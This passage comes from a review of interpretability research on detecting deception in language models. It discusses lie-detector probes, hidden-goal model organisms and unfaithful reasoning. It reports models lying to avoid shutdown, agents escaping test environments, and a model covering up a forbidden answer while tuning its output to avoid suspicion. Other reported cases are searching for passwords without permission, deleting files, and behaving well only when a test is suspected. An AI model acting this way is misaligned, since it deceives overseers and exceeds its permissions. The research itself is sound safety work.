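1. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But researchers must still establish what the model believes, and they must decide whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood.
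2. They could take labels from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which is convincing evidence when the model states a plan to mislead. With these labels, however, all unspoken deception counts as honesty, and a detector that merely recognises talk of deceiving could get a perfect score. Future models may also deceive without writing out the plan.
3. They could train a belief or a habit of lying into a model organism. Training may produce only a conditioned response, and researchers have to check whether the belief took hold by the same uncertain methods they use on other models. The check gets harder if they also train the model to conceal the belief.
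4. They could study deception that arises in realistic tasks. Such cases involve real actions, but they have more possible explanations. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in such settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to incidents since then in which agents escaped their test environments and attempted to mislead people. These are better candidates, but each one needs its own investigation.
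5. They could train detectors on simple cases and hope that the detectors generalise. Smith and colleagues do not predict that this will fail. Their objection is that nobody can confirm a success without trusted examples of strategic deception.

The fifth workaround is close to the fourth premise of the testbed argument. The objection matters because a developer would need good evidence that a detector works before, say, halting a deployment in response to its alarm.

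### Detectors and unfamiliar lies

Even with imperfect labels, researchers can test whether a detector trained on one kind of lie recognises another. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. In some settings models contradicted facts they had stated when asked neutrally, and in others they played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown or changed their answers to please a user. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case, which doesn't happen with labels for grammatical agreement or addition.

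The detectors were copies of Gemma 3 fine-tuned to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the model without fine-tuning. At 0.75, a detector ranks an honest answer above a lie in a quarter of comparisons. Detectors transferred best between similar settings. For instance, training on false claims of being unable to do one task helped them detect deliberately bad chess.

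These detectors were language models rather than probes, so poor transfer is not limited to methods that read activations. Hopkins and colleagues also suspect that some responses labelled as lies were not lies. In one setting, a star beside a wrong option led models to choose it and then give an unrelated justification. A model may have no access to the star's influence, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had no access to how it added 36 and 59. If so, training taught the detector to label honest mistakes as lies.

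Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on lies that differ in subject and motive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four of its datasets to test probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. It added 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the usual training data. The first two columns of figures give the AUROC of the ordinary linear probe at two depths. The last column gives the score of a probe trained on one half of each dataset and tested on the other half, using later-layer activations from a follow-up question about deception.

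| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations in every dataset contained something that separated lies from honest answers, though it may have been a topic or a style of reply. The probes trained on other lies often failed to find it. A score of 0.13 means the probe ranked the honest answer as the more deceptive one 87% of the time. Reversing the probe's scores would work on this dataset but make it fail on the first, so a developer would have to know beforehand what kind of lie to expect.

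Liars' Bench had already reported a similar score, 0.12, for another model on the hazardous-knowledge lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent these denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications. Another possible explanation, suggested by the square-bracket test, is that the probe partly tracks obedience. A false claim not to know how to make a weapon resembles a refusal, which safety training encourages, so such a probe could score it as honest. Nobody has tested this explanation on the benchmark. Moustafa and colleagues also found that replacing activations with SAE features brought no consistent improvement.

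Deception may be too broad a category for one detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used separate honest and dishonest prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgery. Grammatical agreement also takes several forms. Yao and colleagues' circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, but researchers could see that failure at once.

Automatic feature labels do not solve the problem either. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) placed 38 models in a game where the secret leader of one side gains by lying about its role, and every model lied at least once. SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting more than 100 deception-related features did not stop the lies, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning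 them. The samples were small, and a game invites role-play, so the deception features may have been inactive because the model represented the exchange as a game, or the labels may have been wrong.

### What a partial explanation cannot rule out

A circuit for agreement supports the claim that certain components account for much of the behaviour. Yao and colleagues could make that claim without finding every component involved, and the IOI circuit supported a similar claim even though it failed the completeness test. But safety often requires the claim that nothing in the model produces deception, and the unexamined components matter most for that claim.

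Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. The circuit may lie in the other 70%. Suppose that before the search there was an even chance that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the method never misses a circuit in the part it examines. The probability that a circuit exists after an empty search is then

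$$\frac{0.5 \times (1 - 0.3)}{0.5 \times (1 - 0.3) + 0.5} \approx 0.41$$

so the search has lowered it only from 50% to 41%. Examining 90% of the computation would lower it to 9%. If the method recognised only half the circuits it examined, the figure would be 35%.

Real cases are harder because no one can yet measure what fraction of a model's computation an analysis covers. A mechanism that activates only in untested circumstances could also look idle when examined directly. A search through SAE features can miss deception too, because a feature with a harmless label may contribute to it, or the SAE may not capture a mechanism that exists in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend precise wording, such as reporting that no deception circuit appeared among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

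The coverage argument applies to behavioural tests as well as interpretability, since neither can prove that a model lacks a dangerous tendency. Barez and colleagues advise using both. They also warn that a capable model might learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation across many components. The agreement and addition studies did not test interpretability methods against models that do this.

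### Refusal is easier to measure

Some behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusal, avoid most of these difficulties. A reader can usually tell whether a model has refused a request without knowing what it believes. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) used 296 clearly harmful requests and counted a reply as compliance if it gave usable help, even alongside a warning.

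They wanted to know whether sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please the user, makes models comply with such requests. In each of three Qwen3.5 models, they found the SAE feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same 1,400 questions. They then trained the models on sycophantic answers while adding that feature's direction to the activations. They reasoned that if the added direction supplied some of the sycophancy during training, the weights would learn less of it. After they removed the direction, the models were less sycophantic than models trained on the same answers without the added direction.

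Refusal did not improve by a similar amount. In the largest model, the sycophancy rate fell by 53.5 percentage points (62% in relative terms), while refusal rose by only 1.7 points (2.1%). In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. Adding randomly chosen features could increase refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did.

Training with the added direction did help when users added pressure, such as praise or disappointment, to the same requests. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had lowered the largest model's refusal rate under pressure by 27.7 points, and adding the direction during training recovered 26.4 of them. The researchers treat some of their training recipes as exploratory, but all three models showed a recovery.

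Wang, Zou and Wu could measure refusal separately from sycophancy because refusal is easy to label. Without that measure, the large fall in sycophancy could have been mistaken for a general gain in safety. A team that steered a feature in the hope of reducing deception would need the same kind of check, but the labels would be much harder to obtain. Refusal also becomes harder to study when the question is why a model complied. Wang, Zou and Wu leave open whether their models recognised the requests as harmful and answered to please the user, because settling this would require an independent measure of what the models recognised.

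### Detectors that do generalise

Some newer detectors trained on simple cases have generalised well. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on true and false statements about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. They added questions with instructions to always answer wrongly, so that the obedient answer was not always the true one. On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe scored 0.98 when true and false answers shared a character prompt. Across three models, it scored at least 0.90 on the role-play tests.

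The extra questions serve the same purpose as attractors in research on subject-verb agreement, because obeying and telling the truth require different answers. But researchers can only block shortcuts they have thought of. An earlier probe on Gemma 4 passed all three tests for known shortcuts almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 under a shared prompt, so at least one more shortcut probably remains unidentified.

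Hollinsworth and colleagues adopted the first workaround, using a large and varied set of conversations to train probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, without trying to detect intent. Most of the 163,016 training conversations came from existing datasets, and in nearly all of them the falsehood contradicted a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation. The labels therefore did not depend on which model the probe was reading, and the team estimated that fewer than 1% of them were wrong.

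They then tested the probes on agents given a secret second task alongside their ordinary work. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best result was an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Steps taken before the agent began its secret task counted as honest, which helps rule out that the probes merely detected the secret instruction. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data. Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their improvement from the first 400 examples and found that combining datasets did not help. The two teams used different kinds of detector and different lies, so it is unclear whether scale explains the difference.

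On eight model organisms that denied their hidden goals, the probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. This is a substantial improvement on an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which found probes ineffective in this setting. But a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, did as well on these models, with a median score of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. A model that concealed its goal better might be harder to detect.

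False alarms also limit how useful a probe with these scores would be in practice. For one organism, the probe caught 94% of lies and flagged 2% of honest answers. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, the probe would flag 94 of the lies and about 2,000 honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

That organism also shows that the changed-belief problem can remain even when a study succeeds. The researchers had trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe separated true from false denials almost perfectly when the prompt identified a business customer. When the prompt identified a free user, it caught only 2% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in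 its role as an assistant to free users, may not believe that it has the goal. If so, the denial is sincere and the probe should not flag it. Otherwise, the probe missed a lie. Finding out which explanation is correct would require a way to establish the model's belief without relying on the probe.

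## Safety work that used or grew out of these studies

Safety researchers share several tools with researchers who study grammar and arithmetic, but this is weak evidence of influence, since both groups may have taken the tools from somewhere else. The best-documented link is a 2024 study that tested a new method on subject-verb agreement and then used it to remove an unwanted bias from a classifier.

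### From verb agreement to a biased classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of SAE features, which are often easier to interpret than attention heads or neurons. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Each SAE splits an activation *x* into

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

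where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of a feature, *f<sub>i</sub>* is how active that feature is, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to capture. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept them in the circuit as components of their own, so the explanation shows how much of the work nobody can interpret.

In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks and colleagues adapted agreement sentences from Finlayson and colleagues' 2021 study, using pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They estimated each feature's effect with attribution patching, averaging the slope at ten points between the two inputs, and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while about 1,500 neurons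 were needed to account for half. Arora and colleagues later showed that much of this gap came from measuring the neurons in the wrong place.

For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the threshold until the circuit had 86 components, few enough to read. In one pathway, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the inserted clause help carry this information to the end of the clause. Much of the same circuit handled "The secretaries near the cars". However, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance.

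The researchers then trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the answer perfectly, so the labels could not teach the classifier to rely on profession instead. Marks and colleagues relate this to the worry that, if the answers overseers approve of during training are always the good ones, training cannot teach an advanced model to prefer good answers to merely approved ones.

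Without minimal pairs this time, the researchers estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy by comparing its activation with zero, which gave a circuit of 67 features. They interpreted each feature from the texts that activated it most and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and ablated them. They call this procedure SHIFT.

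The table shows the results on a balanced set of biographies, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of cases where the classifier's output matched the person's gender (50% is chance). The last column gives the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
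| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced labels, which SHIFT does not use. The researchers had also tried to choose neurons by interpreting them, but gave up because they could interpret almost none.

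The researchers clearly transferred a method from agreement to a problem with some bearing on safety within a single study, but no finding about grammar carried over. The method also worked without minimal pairs, which is encouraging for work on deception. But gender is easy to recognise in a list of words, and the researchers had chosen a dataset known for that signal. Someone reading the features of a model with a hidden goal might not know which ones to remove.

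Other researchers have reused both parts of the study. *RelP* (2025) tests its own attribution method on the same agreement task with the same SAEs, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) produces new circuits for the biography classifier using SAEs specialised for rare concepts.

### A model with a hidden goal

Samuel Marks, a lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also led a 2025 study that used an auditing game. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Teams who did not know the goal then tried to discover it.

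Lindsey and colleagues, who later examined the same model, summarise how the researchers created the goal. They first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed the biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases. It then began to act on the others too, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general, not just a list of habits. The training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motives secret when asked.

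The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team had neither and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. Their success does not show that SAEs were necessary, because the training data described the biases openly and a good search could lead a team to the goal without examining the model's internals. The fourth team's failure shows that access matters, but not whether a team needs the weights, the training data or both.

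*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists the extraction of a hidden goal among the discoveries for which SAEs have been useful. Marks and colleagues took SAEs from earlier work on general text, not from grammar research, and used agreement to check what they could do. The audit shares its design with the IOI and addition studies, in that somebody knows the right answer and can mark the attempts. The audit also shares a lead author with the work on agreement, but that is only circumstantial evidence that this standard of evidence came from there.

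Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal when they applied attribution graphs to this model. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on any conversations. One feature responded to descriptions of the Oxford study. To see when else it was active, they wrote 100 short questions and statements and presented each one both as a message to an assistant and as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 conversations but in only one of the plain versions, a request for a poem. This comparison works like a minimal pair, since only the format changes. The result suggests that training had linked the idea of reward-model biases to the model's role as an assistant.

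They then traced three biased answers and suppressed the features related to the biases:

- After a one-line poem, the probability that the model would begin a second verse about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%.
- After a list of law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations told the user to call the emergency number 911 and 56% urged the user to vote. With the features suppressed, the figures were 6% and 0%.
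- When the user asked for the best ingredient for soup, the answer changed from "chocolate" to "vegetables". But the graph showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came from other pathways, which were active for recipes in general.

The model had been trained directly to recommend chocolate but never to add the verse. Lindsey and colleagues infer that direct training gave the model a separate habit of recommending chocolate, which barely depends on the general goal. A developer who found and removed the goal might therefore leave some of the behaviour in place.

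These experiments are good evidence that the features influence the biased answers. They are weaker evidence that attribution graphs could uncover an unknown goal, because the researchers knew which features to look for. The same team could check its labels for addition features against a grid of sums, but it had no equivalent check for a wish to please reward models. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

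The same team used the same method to make the attribution graphs for addition and for the hidden goal. But addition was one of about a dozen subjects in the study, so it was more a demonstration of the method than its origin.

### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Arithmetic was more useful when Lindsey and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, because researchers know what a real computation should produce.

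When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its reasoning said. The researchers then gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, but the true value is about 0.76. The graph showed Haiku working backwards from the user's answer, through features for "4" and for dividing by 5. Suppressing those features moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root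 problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer.

The last test needs no access to the model's internals. A researcher who varied only the hint would have discovered that Haiku relied on it. In a larger behavioural study, Anthropic gave hints to two models that reason in writing, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. The attribution graph added an account of how Haiku used the hint, but it did not explain why Haiku attended to the hint, because the method does not trace the causes of attention.

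*Believe it or Not* (Singhal and Kumar, 2026) tested whether existing tools could detect such concealment in a model trained for it. Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The trained model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without.

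They then applied public transcoders that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma. They reasoned that where a transcoder fails to reproduce the retrained model's activations, training has probably added a new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active on every prompt they tested but never active in the original model, so these features may be part of a hiding mechanism.

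However, the retrained model also differed in harmless ways, such as the format of its answers, and the transcoders could not distinguish these changes from the use of hints. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. Singhal and Kumar also found a correlation of 0.971 between the patterns of failures for right and wrong hints, and took this as proof that the model conceals hints whatever they contain. A change of format would also produce a high correlation, so the result is weaker evidence for a general hiding mechanism than they claimed. A warning that the model had changed would have been correct but of little use, because developers already know that training changes a model.

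### Wrong answers to sums with a known answer

Arithmetic also lets researchers test whether a model's activations contain the correct answer when its output is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". They built 12 datasets, five of them on arithmetic, and fine-tuned eight base models on each, producing 96 models.

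In the addition dataset, the model reads a completed sum and a name, and answers true or false. Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of the correct total. For 23 + 14, Alice accepts 37, while Bob rejects 37 and accepts 47. Because Bob's answers follow a rule, a researcher can say exactly which ones are false.

The researchers imagined a future in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, and only when the model is behaving well. They trained linear probes on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. For addition, a question was harder if the smaller of the two numbers was larger. They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it closed:

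$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

where *A* is the probe's AUROC at predicting the truth, the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's hard questions. On average the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79 and recovered about 75% of the gap. For addition it recovered 81%.

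When the model gave Bob's wrong answer, its activations usually still contained the right one, most clearly in the middle layers. Probes on later layers more often matched what the model was about to say, so a researcher who chose a late layer could have mistaken Bob's answer for the model's knowledge. Varied wording made the right answer harder to recover. For Mistral 7B, average recovery across all the probing methods fell from 63% to 41% when the questions came in many styles, though the best method lost only 4 points.

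Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's behaviour without any examples of it. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case lay from that normal range. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, and scores on the arithmetic datasets were mostly close to 1. Detection was worse on three datasets where the models had not learned to answer very differently as Bob, which suggests that the detectors were picking up the change in behaviour and not just the name.

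This work used arithmetic to study untrustworthy output. It relies on the first premise of the testbed argument, that researchers know the right answers, but not on how models add. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiments on networks with a different architecture, so the design has become a standard test.

Bob's answers are a trained response to a name rather than strategic deception, and the model may represent the task as predicting what Bob would say. A model trying to mislead someone might represent the truth differently.

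### Traces of narrow training

The hidden-goal model, the quirky models and Singhal and Kumar's Gemma all acquired their flaws through fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about successes on such models. Its researchers ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at the first five tokens, in the middle layer. For each position *j* they calculated the average difference

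$$\bar{\delta}_j = \operatorname{average}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

where *h* is the activation. They then translated this difference into the words it most resembled, and separately used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and steering made it answer a request for a joke with text about baking. For a model trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats, the ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

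The researchers tested 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

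The researchers suspect these traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. A flaw that arises during a developer's normal training, among millions of varied examples, may leave no such trace, so a method that finds planted flaws could fail on natural ones.

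The 33 organisms did not include the hidden-goal model or the quirky models, so it is uncertain how far the warning applies to them. The hidden-goal model does show something similar, in that its feature for reward-model biases was active in every conversation, including ones about unrelated subjects. Lindsey and colleagues see this as a sign that the goal had become a deep part of the assistant's character, but it could also be a side effect of repeated training on one subject. Either way, a feature that is always active is easier to find than one that appears only when a model has a chance to act on its goal.

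### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 is one of the best-known uses of interpretability in a safety test, though it did not involve a circuit or a planted flaw. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model did nothing wrong in 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. But in over 80% of them the model also remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

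Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in activation space that might represent this suspicion. Ten of the 14 they chose were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from those on another, using pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

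Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, although most produced rates between 0% and 5%. Steering against ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength reduced mentions of tests less and never caused misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Elazar and colleagues had used random directions for the same purpose in their work on BERT, but such controls are common, and Anthropic may not have learned the practice from research on grammar.

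*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the result revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned roughly 8% of the time and had deliberately behaved well to pass. Anthropic's own account is more cautious. The 8% figure comes from the most effective steering directions, and with only 100 scenarios it is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The effect was a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios.

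The experiment also does not show why the awareness mattered. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, which would not require a plan to deceive. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or the directions may have captured a tendency to behave well along with awareness of tests. The researchers checked whether the features mattered without steering by examining 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance.

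The simple directions were about as useful as the SAE features, which had taken far more effort to produce. In a separate set of longer tests, only two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour, one an SAE feature and the other the difference between two prompts. The DeepMind team considered this a disappointing result for SAEs. The experiment needed a pair of contrasting prompts, a way to steer and a random control, but no account of how the model recognises a test.

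### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has since regularly included such evidence in its system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that researchers monitored the model's features to investigate cases in which it deceived by omission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools for investigating behaviour. For that model, Anthropic also repeated the steering against evaluation awareness.

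In one example from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

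The internal evidence helped to separate the model's accidental discovery of the answer from its later cover-up. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it had not been looking for the answer. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion became active as the model chose the margin. The features support this account, but the model's written reasoning had already revealed the cover-up, so the case does not show that the features would have exposed a model that did not write out its reasoning. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that the labels on such features can be misleading.

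Steering provided a better test of what some features do. In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Turning the feature down made the model work by ordinary means. Turning it up also stopped the search, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. The IOI and agreement studies had already found active components that work against a behaviour, and this was a similar case involving a behaviour that matters for safety. A monitor could use the feature as a warning, but a developer who assumed it caused the search would misjudge the effect of strengthening it.

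The researchers also studied what led an earlier version of the model to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering towards calm or relaxed states made these actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. The same states were also more active before destructive actions in unsteered sessions, which strengthens the evidence that they contribute to such actions.

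The researchers had less success explaining how later training had changed the model's behaviour. The effects of individual features often changed during that training, so a rise in a feature's activity did not have a stable meaning. Yao and colleagues had seen components change roles in an agreement circuit, but only during the pretraining of small models. Anthropic's result extends the concern to the later training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data explained an unwanted behaviour better than the features did.

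More recent cards also use internal evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this distinction had only modest effects on its behaviour.

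Measuring how often a model has unspoken awareness of being tested is harder than showing that it can. For Mythos Preview, the researchers used probes and a tool that describes activations in words to classify the turns in a set of automated tests. They classified 7.6% of the turns as showing awareness, most of it unspoken, and 83.0% as showing none. They could not confidently classify the remaining 9.4%.

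## How much effort simple tasks deserve

The safety work in Anthropic's system cards did not depend on knowing how a model handles grammar or sums. Researchers therefore disagree about whether people working on AI safety should still study such tasks. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published opposing answers within a week of each other.

### Measuring progress on proxy tasks

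In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Its argument has four main premises:

1. Researchers easily mistake an interesting result for progress, so they need objective tests.
2. Present models already behave in ways that matter for safety, so researchers can build those tests around real problems.
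3. Partial understanding is often enough, as when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested.
4. Tiny models are so unlike the most capable ones that a finding may be a quirk of the model studied.

The team concludes that an additional researcher would usually do the most good by working on a proxy task. This is a measurable task on current models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress on a real safety goal. One example is the auditing game in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal.

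The first premise comes partly from the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which it judged by how closely they reproduced a model's activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more by testing the prediction that, if SAE features are easier to interpret, classifiers built on them should handle unfamiliar data better. They mostly did not, and the team cut back its SAE research.

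The team holds work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, requiring an especially convincing safety goal and proxy task. But it also says that interpretability has contributed to safety mostly through methodology. Facts about a model very unlike future systems are seldom useful in themselves, and studying such a model mainly shows which methods work.

That point supports some work on simple tasks. The IOI circuit could be a valuable test of methods even if no future model contains anything like it. Mueller and colleagues used IOI and arithmetic this way in their benchmark. Their results also support the higher standard, because methods that nearly tied on those tasks differed on school science questions.

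### When success on a proxy carries over

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports DeepMind's change of direction, warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team had raised the same problem. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep testing on new kinds of data and to replace a proxy that has drifted from the goal. But researchers need some independent evidence about the goal to notice the drift, and this is scarce for deception.

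*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes the related argument that pragmatic tools postpone the work of understanding a model instead of avoiding it. A deception probe takes little effort to train, but validating it requires knowing when a model was really deceiving someone. Developers also need the probe's scores on many harmless models to decide which scores should worry them, and those models may differ in the length or style of their answers. The objection doesn't apply to a probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because a reader can judge from the text whether one has worked.

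Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examine what researchers would need to know before expecting success on a proxy to carry over. They use refusal as an example and distinguish three claims:

- Certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- Changing those activations changes how often it refuses on the prompts tested.
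- On one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, but even the third does not show that the change would work against a new kind of jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues also note that researchers can separate two concepts only if their data vary one without the other. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays, nobody can tell from it whether a direction represents cheerfulness or holidays. Grammar and arithmetic make it easy to vary one concept at a time, so researchers can use them to test whether a method confuses two concepts even when the data can separate them.

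Another worry is that the pragmatic approach could favour the wrong research. Reading a model's activations takes more work than prompting it, but under this approach researchers judge both by the same score. A project that taught researchers something about the model without improving the score might then lose support. The DeepMind team partly answers this by accepting any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation as a proxy task. Many studies of agreement and IOI would qualify, though the team would still ask how the explanation mattered for safety.

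### The case for full understanding

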